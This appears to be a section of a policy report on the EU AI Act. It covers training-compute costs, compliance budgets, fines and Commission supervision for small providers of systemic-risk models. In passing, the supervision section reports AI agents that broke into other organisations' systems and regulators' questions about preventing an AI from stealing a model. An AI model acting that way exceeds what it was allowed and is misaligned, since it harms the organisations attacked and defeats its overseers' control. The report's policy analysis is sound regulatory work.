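Training a systemic-risk model takes a lot of money but not many people. Most of the cost is computing power, which a company can rent. At late-2026 prices, a run of 10^25 FLOP takes roughly $26 million in rented chips, and the example lab's run of 2×10^26 FLOP takes about $520 million. The stricter duties probably cost the lab a few million euros a year, which is little compared with the cost of its training run but would be a heavy burden for a company that only just crosses the threshold.

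### The cost of a training run

Developers usually estimate training compute with a simple formula:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Training a model takes about six operations per parameter for each token, two to make the prediction and four to calculate how to adjust the parameters. Examples in the Commission's guidelines follow the same formula. *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* by PPC Land reproduces one in which training a model with 3.8 billion parameters on 3.3 trillion tokens takes 7.5×10^22 FLOP.

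A model with 100 billion parameters reaches 10^25 FLOP after training on about 17 trillion tokens. The example lab could have reached 2×10^26 FLOP by training a model with a trillion parameters on 33 trillion tokens.

To convert FLOP into money, Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, divide by the speed that a chip achieves in practice and multiply the resulting chip-hours by the rent. This takes three assumptions:

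- **Chip speed.** Nvidia's H100, a common training chip, has a peak speed of 9.89×10^14 FLOP per second.
- **Utilisation.** Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so training achieves only a fraction of the peak. Denain and Wu assume 15% to 35% for the H800, a version of the H100 with slower connections. The table below uses 35%. Another example in the guidelines, a model trained for 370,000 H100-hours, implies about 50%.
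- **Rent.** In November 2026 the median advertised price of an H100 was $3.26 an hour reserved and $3.92 on demand, according to Sarı, in *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index*. Customers often pay less than the advertised price. An index of actual transactions stood at $2.74 in mid-October, as EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports.

At 35% utilisation, one H100 performs about 1.25×10^18 FLOP an hour.

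| | 10^25 FLOP | Example lab, 2×10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Chip-hours at 35% utilisation | 8 million | 160 million |
| H100s needed to finish in 90 days | 3,700 | 74,000 |
| Rent at $3.26 an hour | $26 million | $520 million |
| Low case: 50% utilisation, $2.74 an hour | $15 million | $310 million |
| High case: 15% utilisation, $3.92 an hour | $73 million | $1.5 billion |

At an assumed exchange rate of $1.15 to the euro, the lab's run costs about €450 million.

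A company can lower these figures by training with less precise numbers. The same type of chip performs about 1.5×10^15 FLOP per second in an 8-bit format, which would cut the rent for 10^25 FLOP to about $17 million at the same utilisation. The European Commission (2025) counts every operation the same, whatever its precision, so a company that trains in 8-bit still reaches the threshold after the same number of operations.

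No headcount appears in this arithmetic. A run 20 times larger needs 20 times the chip-hours, but nothing like 20 times the engineers.

Finding the chips may be harder than paying for them. When SemiAnalysis asked GPU providers for as few as 64 H100s or H200s in early 2026, half had sold out (*The Great GPU Shortage*, 2026). Smaller labs mostly rent chips on contracts of one to three years. On a one-year contract, the example lab would need to run about 18,000 H100s all year.

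### Experiments and the rules for counting compute

The final training run is only part of what a developer spends on computing. Denain and Wu estimate that final runs took 9.6% of OpenAI's research and development compute spending in 2024. The share was 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, two smaller Chinese developers that disclosed their spending when they went public. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and models that the companies never released.

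The Commission's guidelines leave many of these experiments out of the FLOP total. A provider must count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, including compute used to generate private synthetic data. If it generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, it must count the compute used to generate all 100. But it can leave out safety evaluations, failed experiments, and research that helped only through what its staff learned.

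The estimate has to be accurate to within 30%, so a company that reports 9×10^24 FLOP may have used as much as 1.17×10^25, which is over the threshold. It should document its assumptions in case the AI Office asks.

If the example lab's final run took the same share of its compute spending as MiniMax's, the lab would have spent about $2.3 billion (€2 billion) on computing in total. Rented chips don't appear as assets on the balance sheet, so the lab's investors would have had to provide this money on top of most of the €800 million it still has. This much funding is unusual for a company of 120 people, but Mistral raised €1.7 billion in one round when it had around 350 employees.

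The lab could save money by copying methods that larger developers have already tested, but data from three companies are too limited to settle this. MiniMax's higher share fits the idea that followers need fewer experiments, but Z.ai's share does not.

A company at the threshold needs much less. If a $26 million final run takes between a tenth and a quarter of the company's compute budget, the total budget is roughly $100 million to $260 million. MiniMax spent $141 million on research compute in a year, and Z.ai spent $216 million.

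### How many models are above the threshold

The research group Epoch AI lists 33 models that it estimates used at least 10^25 FLOP, and another 22 that it cannot confidently place below that figure. The newest models on the list date from around mid-2025, so the true number by December 2026 is surely much higher.

Many of the estimates are rough because few developers publish their training compute, so Epoch AI often infers it from a model's benchmark scores. When it tested this method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. A model estimated at 1.5×10^25 could easily be below the threshold.

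Forecasts suggest that the class will keep growing. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, a study on GovAI's website, forecasts 103 to 306 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP, half the compute of the example lab's run, by the start of 2027 and over 200 by 2030. The 2027 figure is a median and only a loose guide, since Epoch AI's lower and higher scenarios for that year are about 10 and 80 models.

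Meanwhile, training frontier models is getting more expensive. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) found that the cost of the largest runs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* now gives growth rates of 3.5-fold a year for cost and fivefold a year for training compute.

The cost of a fixed amount of compute, by contrast, is falling. Since 2023, a dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more performance each year, so the same computing power costs about a third less each year. Over time, this lets more companies afford 10^25 FLOP.

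Renters did not benefit from that decline in 2026. SemiAnalysis found that the price of a one-year H100 contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, which raised the rent for 10^25 FLOP from about $14 million to $19 million. The shortage has thus made the threshold harder to reach for small companies, which are more likely to rent, but a well-funded start-up can still afford it.

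### Small teams near or above the threshold

Inflection AI, a small Californian start-up, crossed the threshold before the AI Act became law. It reported that it had trained its Inflection-2 model with 10^25 FLOP in 2023. It raised $1.3 billion that year and had about 70 employees in early 2024.

The table compares this case with more recent models from small and medium-sized teams. Staff numbers come from company statements and press reports. For rows marked "formula", the estimate is 6 × parameters × tokens, using the developer's published figures.

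| Model | Developer's staff | Estimated FLOP | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection-2 (2023) | about 70 | 1.0×10^25 | Developer's statement |
| Mistral Large 2 (2024) | under 250 | 2.1×10^25 | Epoch AI, from hardware and benchmarks |
| DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) | 150–200 | 3.3×10^24 | Formula |
| MiniMax's Hailuo 02 (2025) | under 400 | about 7×10^24 | Denain and Wu's cost estimate |
| Mistral Large 3 (December 2025) | about 350 | near 10^25 | Number of chips |
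| Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 (January 2026) | about 300 | 5.9×10^24 | Formula |
| Arcee AI's Trinity Large (January 2026) | about 30 | 1.3×10^24 | Formula |

Mistral is the clearest recent case. Its Large 2 model was on the market by the end of 2024, when the company still had well under 250 staff. Mistral trained Large 3 on 3,000 H200 chips, which have the same peak speed as the H100, but has not published how long the training took. At 35% utilisation, the chips would reach 10^25 FLOP in about 16 weeks.

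The training cost of Hailuo 02, a video model, is particularly uncertain. Denain and Wu estimate it at about $18 million, with a range of $5 million to $51 million. On their assumptions about price and utilisation, $18 million would buy about 7×10^24 FLOP and $51 million about 2×10^25.

The formula probably underestimates the compute that counts under the Act. It covers the main training on a fixed body of text but leaves out most of the later reinforcement learning and the compute used to generate private synthetic data, both of which the guidelines include. Kimi K2.5 could therefore be closer to the threshold than the table suggests.

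Arcee AI's team of about 30 trained a large model from scratch, using an eighth of the 10^25 threshold compute. Most of the other recent models fall short of the threshold by a factor of 1.5 to 3. A small company could therefore realistically provide a systemic-risk model, though such cases are still rare, and no model in the table is near the example lab's 2×10^26. The models on Epoch AI's list closest to that figure are Claude Opus 4, speculatively estimated at 1.5×10^26, and Grok-3, at 4.6×10^26, both from much larger companies.

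### High capability with less compute

A small company can also get a powerful model without reaching the threshold. One method is distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The new model learns to produce text like the stronger model's answers or written reasoning, so it does not have to learn everything from raw data.

Suppose the example lab made its smaller model, the one with 6×10^24 FLOP, this way. Its large model has a trillion parameters and generates 1.5 trillion tokens. Generating text takes about two operations per parameter per token, so this uses 3×10^24 FLOP. The lab then trains a model with 50 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens, including the new text, which takes another 3×10^24 FLOP.

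Under the guidelines, the lab counts the compute for both steps but not the 2×10^26 FLOP it used to train the large model, so the total is below the threshold. If it had instead cut the large model down and continued training from those weights, it would have had to count the 2×10^26 FLOP too, for a total of 2.06×10^26. The two methods could produce equally capable models, but the presumption would apply only to the second model.

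A company can also distil another company's model, and compute is a poor measure of what it gains by doing so. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's disclosure that MiniMax had extracted over 13 million exchanges from Claude. As an illustration, if each exchange contained 2,000 tokens and Claude used a trillion parameters per token (Anthropic does not publish its size), producing them all would have taken about 5×10^22 FLOP, or 0.5% of the threshold.

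Better algorithms also reduce the compute a developer needs. DeepSeek-V3, for example, has a mixture-of-experts design, which uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. If it had used all of them, training would have taken about 6×10^25 FLOP instead of 3.3×10^24.

Epoch AI's test of its method for estimating training compute from benchmark scores gives a rough idea of how far performance and compute can diverge. Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B used 7.9×10^24 FLOP, but Epoch AI estimated 1.5×10^25 from the model's scores. DeepSeek-V2 used 10^24 FLOP and performed like a model trained with over four times as much. Some of this difference is error in the method, which underestimated the compute of other models.

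Smaller models also catch up with the frontier quickly. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, the best open models that run on a single consumer graphics chip are a year or less behind the most advanced ones. Among open-weight models of any size, the lag on Epoch AI's capability index has averaged only four months since January 2026. These measures cover general ability, and a model could be further behind on a specific dangerous ability, such as helping with biological weapons.

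### Designation below 10^25 FLOP

The Commission can still put a model in the stricter class if it is highly capable but falls below the threshold. It can do so on its own initiative or after a qualified alert, which is a formal warning from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. Annex XIII of the Act lists the criteria, which include the model's size, benchmark results and use across the EU, according to *What Open-Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act's Rules* (2025), a guide on Hugging Face's website. Under the Annex, a model is presumed to have a high impact on the internal market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it.

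The Commission has had this power since 2 August 2025, but no designation of a small developer's model has come to light.

A small company would find it difficult to plan for designation. A developer can forecast its compute months before a run ends, but it may not know how capable a distilled model is until the model has been trained and tested. The company could then need a Framework, outside evaluators and a security programme that it had not budgeted for.

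The standard is also relative, because a model has to match the most advanced models of its time. One that only matches last year's best models would probably escape designation, even if those models were dangerous. This makes some sense, since a model adds less risk when others like it are already available. But if the earlier models were available only through their developers' servers, with filters against misuse, a small company that publishes the weights of a comparable model could add a good deal of risk.

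### Published estimates of compliance costs

There is very little evidence on what the stricter duties cost. The only public estimate made specifically for models appears to be *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023), a memo by The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit. The memo names no funder. The Future Society published it just before the final negotiations on the Act and used it to argue for stricter rules, so it is best read as a contribution to that debate.

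The Future Society costed Article 28b of the European Parliament's draft, which it considered the most demanding version under discussion. It combined public data with interviews at AI companies and evaluation organisations. The results, rounded to the nearest thousand euros, were as follows:

| Cost per model | 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal evaluations | €363,000 | €483,000 | €644,000 |
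| External evaluations | €101,000 | €138,000 | €410,000 |
| Documentation and quality management | €360,000 | €360,000 | €360,000 |
| Total | €824,000 | €981,000 | €1,414,000 |
| Share of investment in the model | 1.34% | 0.42% | 0.07% |

The Future Society assumed that internal evaluations would require five extra full-time staff for three months at San Francisco salaries, and that the time needed would rise by a third for every tenfold increase in compute. It assumed that external evaluations would require ten expert-days a month at $3,000 a day, a flat fee of €30,000 and the company's own staff time. An ordinary evaluation would last one month and a stringent one three months. It also assumed that a model might fail its first evaluation and need a second, with a probability that rose from 10% for the smallest models to 90% for the largest.

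The percentages look low partly because The Future Society compared these costs with a very large investment. It counted the price of buying all the chips, plus a year of staff costs at about half of OpenAI's 2022 level, for a total of €234 million at 10^25 FLOP. A company would pay €23 million to rent the chips instead, and the same €981,000 is about 4% of that, ten times the published share.

The estimate also assumes the company already has a team to test its models for dangerous behaviour and counts only the additional work. This was reasonable for OpenAI, but a new lab would have to build the team first. The memo leaves out the cost of protecting the weights, tracking incidents and giving evaluators access after release. It was also written before the Code existed, so it could not cover the Code's specific requirements, such as the Model Report.

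The Future Society took its figure for documentation and quality management from the Commission's 2021 impact assessment, which dealt with high-risk AI systems. It assumed that the greater complexity of general-purpose models and the looser requirements of Article 28b would roughly cancel out. That assumption is a guess, but the figure makes up more than a third of the total at 10^25 FLOP.

Official figures do not show what compliance costs the provider of a systemic-risk model. The Commission's 2021 assessment could not estimate the cost of Chapter V because legislators added the chapter later. *How to Comply With the EU's AI Act*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, cites an estimate by Germany's Federal Statistical Office of roughly $600,000 to start and $100,000 a year, but this again concerns a high-risk system. The same article notes that the Code gives no cost, only the remark that assessing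 and mitigating systemic risks "merits significant investment of time and resources".

### A budget for the example lab

Extending The Future Society's method to 2×10^26 FLOP gives about €1.5 million for the example lab, or 0.3% of the rent for its training run. A budget that includes security and a new evaluation team comes out several times higher. The one below is an illustration, with an assumed cost of €200,000 a year for each employee:

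| Item | Assumption | First-year cost |
|---|---|---|
| Framework, Model Report and legal work | 3 staff | €0.6 million |
| Internal evaluations | 6 staff | €1.2 million |
| Security | 6 staff and €1 million for equipment and services | €2.2 million |
| Outside evaluators | 8 people for 20 days at $3,000 a day | €0.4 million |
| Chips for evaluations | 500 H100s for four weeks at $3.26 an hour | €1.0 million |
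| Total | 15 staff | €5.4 million |

Eight outside evaluators are enough to put two people on each of the four risks that every signatory has to consider, and the 20 days match the testing time that is appropriate for most risks under the Code. At the average salary in The Future Society's team, about €290,000, the total would be €6.7 million.

The price of outside evaluation is the least reliable figure here, because the daily rate dates from 2023 and evaluators of dangerous capabilities do not generally publish their fees. The AI Office's 2025 tender for technical help in assessing systemic risks was worth about €9 million, which suggests that thorough work across several risks costs millions. Some methods also cost far more than others. A human uplift study, which measures how much better people perform a task with the model's help, would cost €300,000 if it paid 100 participants €150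 a day for 20 days, not counting researchers' pay.

Even if the budget is too low by half, the lab can afford to comply. €5.4 million is about 1.2% of the rent for its training run and 0.7% of its balance sheet. It is also more than half of the lab's annual turnover, which would be a serious problem for a company that had to pay for compliance out of sales. But the lab pays for both training and compliance mainly with its investors' money, so the training cost is a fairer comparison.

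Staffing may be a bigger problem than money. Fifteen people are an eighth of the lab's employees, and experts in biology, cyberattacks and model evaluation are scarce. Hiring them takes time, so the lab would have to start hiring well before the training run ends.

The same budget would be a much heavier burden for a company that trains with exactly 10^25 FLOP, equal to almost a quarter of the €23 million rent, or about a fifth if the evaluation chips were free. But such a company has a better chance of persuading the Commission that its model is not among the most advanced.

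### Fixed costs and costs that grow with use

Most of the lab's compliance costs are fixed, because it needs a Framework, a set of evaluations and a security team whether it has a thousand users or a hundred million. A hundredfold increase in training compute also raises compliance costs by only about 70%, according to The Future Society's figures.

Other costs recur with each model. A second systemic-risk model needs its own Model Report and tests, though the lab could reuse much of its Framework and evaluation software. The lab would most likely have to pay again in full for the outside evaluators and chips, which together make up about €1.4 million of the budget.

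Costs that grow with use depend on how the company offers its model. A company that runs the model on its own servers may have to filter more requests, investigate more suspicious accounts and follow up more incidents as it gains customers. Anthropic reported in early 2025 that a filter against dangerous requests added about 24% to the compute needed to run its model. If a company spends €50 million a year running a model, such a filter would add about €12 million, over twice the example lab's whole budget. Developers have since built cheaper filters, but the cost still rises with every request.

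The example lab avoids most of this expense because other people run its open-weight model on their own computers. It still needs staff to follow reports of serious incidents. It also has to test more thoroughly before release because it cannot filter requests to downloaded copies.

Large providers can spread the fixed costs over far more spending. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing power and infrastructure between July and September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. If its compliance cost 20 times as much as the example lab's, about €108 million a year, this would be only 0.3% of its annualised compute spending. The comparison is not exact, because Anthropic's figure includes the cost of serving customers, while the lab's 1.2% is a share of the rent for one training run. But it is fairly clear that compliance takes a larger share of a small provider's budget,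 even if the amounts are modest for both.

Refusing to sign the Code would save the lab little work. Article 55 would still apply, and the European Commission expects a provider outside the Code to explain how its own measures meet the Act, for instance by comparing them with the Code's in a gap analysis. The Commission also warns in its guidelines that such a provider may receive more requests for information and model access. For a lab of 120 people, answering these could easily take more staff time than the Code's reporting would have.

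## Fines and supervision for small providers

Under the AI Act, a small company faces much lower maximum fines for breaking the rules on AI systems than for breaking the rules on general-purpose models. As a model provider, the example lab could be fined up to €15 million, one and a half times its annual turnover. For most breaches of the rules on AI systems, the maximum would be €300,000.

### Two fining rules

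Article 99 covers AI systems. Member States set the penalties, up to ceilings that are each defined by a fixed sum and a percentage of worldwide annual turnover. The higher of the two applies to large companies and, under Article 99(6), the lower applies to SMEs.

The Digital Omnibus on AI extended the lower ceiling on fines to SMCs, but not for prohibited practices, such as certain kinds of social scoring. The new paragraph 6a, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces, refers only to the fines in paragraphs 4 and 5.

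| Breach under Article 99 | Percentage and fixed sum | SMEs | SMCs | Larger companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practices | 7% or €35 million | Lower | Higher | Higher |
| Most other duties | 3% or €15 million | Lower | Lower | Higher |
| Incorrect information to authorities | 1% or €7.5 million | Lower | Lower | Higher |

The lab's maximum fine for a prohibited practice would be €700,000 today, but €35 million if it grew into an SMC with a turnover of €60 million. The legislature was evidently willing to reduce fines for mid-sized companies only for less serious violations. The Omnibus also requires Member States to consider SMCs' interests and economic viability when imposing penalties, as they already had to do for SMEs.

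Under Article 101, the Commission itself fines providers of general-purpose models. The ceiling is 3% of worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, "whichever is higher", with no exception for SMEs or SMCs. The Omnibus did not change this article. The European Commission's *Article 101*, a consolidated text that marks every amendment, shows none, and the amending regulation amends no article between 99 and 111. Small providers cannot rely on the lower ceiling in Article 99(6) either, because it applies only to fines under Article 99.

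| Provider's turnover | 3% of turnover | Ceiling under Article 101 | Ceiling as a share of turnover |
|---|---|---|---|
| €2 million | €60,000 | €15 million | 750% |
| €10 million (example lab) | €300,000 | €15 million | 150% |
| €150 million | €4.5 million | €15 million | 10% |
| €500 million | €15 million | €15 million | 3% |
| €10 billion | €300 million | €300 million | 3% |

The maximum fine is €15 million for companies with turnover of up to €500 million, and it rises with turnover above that. The less a company sells, the larger the share of its turnover that €15 million represents. However, €15 million is only about 1.9% of the lab's balance sheet of €800 million.

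The €15 million ceiling is the same whatever the model's risk or the type of breach. A ten-person company that fails to publish a training summary for a modest model faces the same ceiling as the example lab would for releasing its systemic-risk model untested. The Commission can fine a provider for breaching its duties, refusing access to a model, ignoring a measure the Commission has requested, or failing to answer a request for information or answering it incorrectly. The lab could be fined up to €15 million for carelessly giving wrong information about its model in a letter to the AI Office, but only up to €100,000 for carelessly giving a national authority wrong information about an AI system.

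It is also unclear whose turnover counts. Article 101 refers to the provider's turnover and, unlike Article 99, does not use the word "undertaking". In *ILVA* (2025), a case about data protection fines, the Court of Justice interpreted that word to mean the whole economic unit. If a group with a turnover of €10 billion put its model in a subsidiary with no sales, the maximum fine would be €300 million if the group's turnover counted and €15 million if only the subsidiary's did.

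### Why the rules differ

Neither the Act nor the Omnibus explains why small model providers get no lower maximum fine. The order of drafting may be part of the reason, since the legislature added Chapter V late and may not have extended the SME rule to it. The Omnibus could have corrected this, but it dealt mostly with AI systems, so its omission of Article 101 is weak evidence of a deliberate choice.

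A decent argument for the difference is that, under the lower-of rule, a lab with no sales yet would face a maximum fine of zero, however dangerous its model. The fixed sum avoids this, but it applies to every provider, including small ones whose models pose little risk. The legislature could have kept a lower maximum for those.

### From the ceiling to an actual fine

The Commission's fines can be far below the legal maximum. In April 2025 it fined Apple €500 million under the Digital Markets Act, less than 2% of the maximum, which is 10% of worldwide turnover. No fine under Article 101 was publicly known by early December 2026, so there is no precedent for a model provider of any size.

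When setting a fine, the Commission must consider what the provider did wrong, how serious it was and how long it lasted, "taking due account of the principles of proportionality and appropriateness". The fine must also be "effective, proportionate and dissuasive". Article 101 does not mention the provider's size, whereas Article 99(7) lists the company's size, turnover and market share among the factors for fines relating to AI systems.

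Despite this contrast, a provider's size still matters under Article 101, because a fine can hardly be proportionate if the Commission ignores who has to pay it. In *Musique Diffusion française* (1983), a competition case, the Court of Justice accepted turnover as a rough indication of a company's size and economic power. In *IAZ* (1983), however, it held that the Commission need not reduce a fine because a company is losing money, since a reduction would favour the companies least suited to the market.

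The example lab could use the first case because its turnover is low, but it would have trouble with the second because it has the assets to pay a large fine. Much would depend on what it had done. If it published a training summary two weeks late, the fine should be far below €15 million, and there might be none. If it released its model without evaluating whether it could help with biological weapons, the seriousness of the violation would probably matter more than the lab's size.

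Signing the Code may reduce a provider's fine, because Article 101 requires the Commission to take commitments under a code of practice into account. The Commission's 2025 guidelines describe such commitments as a possible mitigating factor. The article does not guarantee a reduction, though, and a signatory that broke a public commitment might not get one.

The procedure gives companies some protection, but it is expensive to use. Before it imposes a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings. Under the rules in Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), the provider then has at least 21 days to reply in writing, in an official EU language. The provider can see the documents cited in the findings, with confidential passages removed. Only outside lawyers, economists and technical experts whom it hires may see the full file,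 and they have one week to ask for permission to show the provider more of it. A company with a large legal department has to hire outsiders too, but it is more likely to have them on call already. The Commission can give a small company more than 21 days to reply, but the rules do not require it to.

The provider can then go to the Court of Justice, which may cancel or reduce the fine. It may also increase it.

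### Supervisory powers since August 2026

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to investigate and fine model providers. These powers apply wherever the provider is headquartered, as Stan reported, so they cover a small developer in California or Beijing just as they cover one in Paris.

An investigation will usually begin with a request for information. Under *Article 91*, the Commission can ask for the documentation that a provider must keep under Articles 53 and 55, and for anything else it needs to check compliance. The request must set a deadline and mention the possible fines. The AI Office can choose to hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider first. A small company can have a law firm answer for it, but the company remains responsible if the answer is wrong.

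If the documents are not enough, the Commission can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The access it demands must suit the aims of the evaluation, but can include the source code, the weights and the servers that host the model. It can require the provider to turn off any logging that would reveal what the evaluators did. The text on EUR-Lex also allows it to set minimum requirements for speed and capacity, which could be inconvenient for a lab that rents just enough chips to serve its customers.

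The Commission can then ask the provider to comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A provider of a systemic-risk model may instead offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding. This would suit a small company if fixing the problem costs less than litigating.

If ordered to withdraw a model, Google could lose one product among many, while the example lab might lose its only one. Even without a fine, the order could therefore damage the lab more than a €15 million fine would. Yet it would achieve less in the lab's case, because nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded. The Commission therefore has most influence over an open-weight model before release. In urgent cases, if there is prima facie evidence of an infringement, it can impose interim measures before it opens formal proceedings. Under the implementing rules,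 these measures explicitly include keeping a model off the market.

Complaints can also bring a small provider to the Commission's attention. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) lets companies that build on a model report its provider for breaches of Articles 53 to 55. This gives small companies a cheap way to get information from a large supplier, but their own customers can also use it to report them.

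### The first information requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Two days later, Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received them. The Commission confirmed the number on 1 September. *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (The Star, 2026) describes the requests as a preliminary step before any formal investigation.

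Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* gives the most detailed account, from an interview with Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology. The 30 or more companies had to explain how they comply with EU copyright rules. Virkkunen said the Commission had contacted developers that had not published a training summary or had not answered its informal questions about copyright.

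Some developers of the most advanced models also got questions about safety and security. The Commission asked how they prevent people or an AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, how they handle safety recommendations from outsiders, and how they monitor use after release. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers, confirms that those with systemic-risk models received additional questions on Article 55. He says the letters were less simple than their title, "Simple request for information", suggested.

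The Commission did not name the recipients, so outsiders cannot be certain how many were small, but some probably were. There are hardly 30 large developers of general-purpose models in the world, and several of the largest had already published their summaries. Mätzler's firm also acts as EU representative for foreign companies, a service that developers with a European subsidiary have less need to buy.

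According to Virkkunen, the Commission decided which companies to send the copyright questions to based on their conduct, regardless of size. A start-up that had published its summary and answered its emails had little reason to expect a letter. A small company could therefore avoid this round of questions with little effort, since the summary takes much less work than anything in Article 55.

The safety questions are harder to interpret. Virkkunen said that not every provider received a request because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with some for months. A large developer with a policy team in Brussels can maintain such a dialogue more easily than a lab of 120 people. If the Commission chooses recipients this way, a small lab could receive a formal request, backed by fines, on matters that a larger competitor has already settled in conversation.

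A company of any size has good reason to answer the letter. According to Euractiv, if a company doesn't respond, the Commission can send a second request, after which the company risks a fine for failing to reply.

### Staffing and enforcement policy

The AI Office has few people for this work. The unit that evaluates advanced models had 36 staff in late July 2026 (Stan, 2026). A few days later, Fortune (2026) reported that the Office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies, from new firms to OpenAI and DeepSeek. Even if all 38 joined the evaluation unit, it would have 74 staff, fewer than the 100 that the chairs of the Code had called for a year earlier.

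With so few staff, the Office has to choose its targets, and so far it has publicly focused mostly on the largest companies. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that in September a Commission spokesman responded to incidents involving OpenAI's agents by saying that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. The Office also sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests about agents that had broken into other organisations' systems, after finding their voluntary disclosures insufficient, according to *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), which summarises a Euronews report.

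*The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, an answer on the European Commission's help site, calls technical compliance dialogues "a first tool of choice" and reserves the Commission's formal powers for cases where the dialogues are not sufficient. The Commission expected to intensify these dialogues after August. Mätzler described supervision up to then as "very cooperative". Signatories of the Code have the further advantage of knowing fairly clearly what the Office will check, because the Commission promised in its 2025 guidelines to focus on whether they keep to the Code.

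The Commission's answer does not mention size, and no published statement promises small model providers more time, a warning before a fine, or a lower fine. Recital 109 says the way providers comply should take due account of their size, which supports a request for leniency, but it does not mention penalties.

### Discretion and predictability

The Commission's discretion can probably do more to adjust the rules to a small company's size than all the written concessions together. The example lab's budget for its Framework, Model Report and legal work is about €0.6 million a year, and a shorter report would save only part of that. The Commission could fine the lab any amount up to €15 million, or 25 times that budget, for a serious breach. It also decides whether to start with a phone call or a formal request, how long to allow for a reply, and whether to accept commitments and close the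 case.

Discretion is useful because it lets officials distinguish between SMEs that a fixed discount would treat alike. They can recognise that a lab with €800 million and a powerful model, though legally an SME, is not small in any sense that matters for safety. They can also be lenient with a ten-person company whose only fault is a badly completed template.

But the AI Office's discretion will not necessarily favour small companies. A small lab may escape attention because the Office is busy with OpenAI, then face a strict response if an accident makes its model a priority. Being overlooked may not help a lab that wants to comply either, because it misses the discussions in which larger companies learn what the Office expects.

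The lab also cannot plan around an unwritten practice. Its lawyers can tell investors that the maximum fine is €15 million, but they have no Article 101 decisions from which to estimate a likely one. A company with a turnover of €10 billion cannot estimate its likely fine either, but its maximum is 3% of a year's sales, compared with 18 months of sales for the lab. An investor or insurer may well price in a larger fine for the lab than the Commission would ever impose.

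The Commission could reduce this uncertainty without amending the Act. It has published guidelines on how it calculates competition fines, which allow a reduction, in exceptional cases, for companies that cannot pay. The Court of Justice held in *Dansk Rørindustri* (2005) that the Commission may not depart from such guidelines in an individual case without giving reasons compatible with equal treatment. Similar guidelines for Article 101 of the Act could explain how turnover, assets and the model's risk affect the fine. The example lab could then make a usable estimate of its fine, and the Commission could still fine it more heavily than a poorer company with a safer model.

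## Whether lighter duties for small providers conflict with risk-based duties

Lighter duties for small providers conflict with risk-based duties if they leave the public less protected against an equally dangerous model. The Safety and Security chapter creates some conflict, though much less than critics on both sides suggest. Under the chapter, a small company may not accept more risk than a large one, but it may show the AI Office less and have fewer people check its decisions. Either could allow a serious mistake to go unnoticed.

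### Allowed risk, effort and evidence

A rule can adjust three things to a provider's size:

- **Allowed risk:** how dangerous a model may be when the provider releases it.
- **Effort:** how much work the provider does to find and reduce the danger.
- **Evidence:** how much the provider shows the regulator about that work.

Similarly, in food safety, a café can reasonably keep a shorter hygiene log than a factory (evidence) and spend less time cleaning its one kitchen (effort), but it may not sell food with more salmonella in it (allowed risk).

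Allowing small AI companies to take more risk would contradict Article 56(2)(d) of the Act, which ties measures to the severity and probability of harm. Requiring less work from them does no damage if they still get the same result, for example because they have only one model to look after, but it does if the skipped work would have uncovered a danger. Requiring less evidence does not change how dangerous a model is, but it makes a company's mistakes harder for the AI Office to notice.

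The chapter's glossary gives a provider's size little role in the first two. Samwald and colleagues define "appropriate" as "suitable and necessary" for assessing or mitigating systemic risk. This definition includes two of the three parts of the EU's proportionality test but omits the third, that a burden must not be excessive in relation to its aim. So where the chapter calls for "appropriate" safeguards or safety margins, a company cannot argue from the definition that they cost too much for a firm of its size. It could still invoke the general principle of proportionality to challenge a Commission decision.

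### The example lab beside a large provider

Suppose a company with 20,000 staff trains a model identical to the example lab's. Both companies have signed the chapter and plan to publish the weights.

| Part of the chapter | Large provider | Example lab | What differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision to release | Only if the risks are acceptable | Same | Nothing |
| Internal evaluations and safeguards | State-of-the-art tests, robust safeguards | Same | Nothing |
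| Oversight | Board committee or independent body | One board member | Effort |
| Monitoring executive | Must not also run research | May not have to be separate | Effort |
| Assurance | Audit function | Board reviews the process itself | Effort |
| Outside evaluation | Required unless nobody qualified is available | Same rule, but the lab may find it harder to hire | Effort and evidence |
| Model Report | Full detail | Less detail if capacity requires it | Evidence |

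An example with invented numbers helps show which differences matter. Suppose each company's own tests miss 10 of every 100 models that are too dangerous to release. Outside evaluators catch half of those 10. The AI Office then catches a fifth of the remaining 5 if it has a full report, but only a tenth if it has a thin one.

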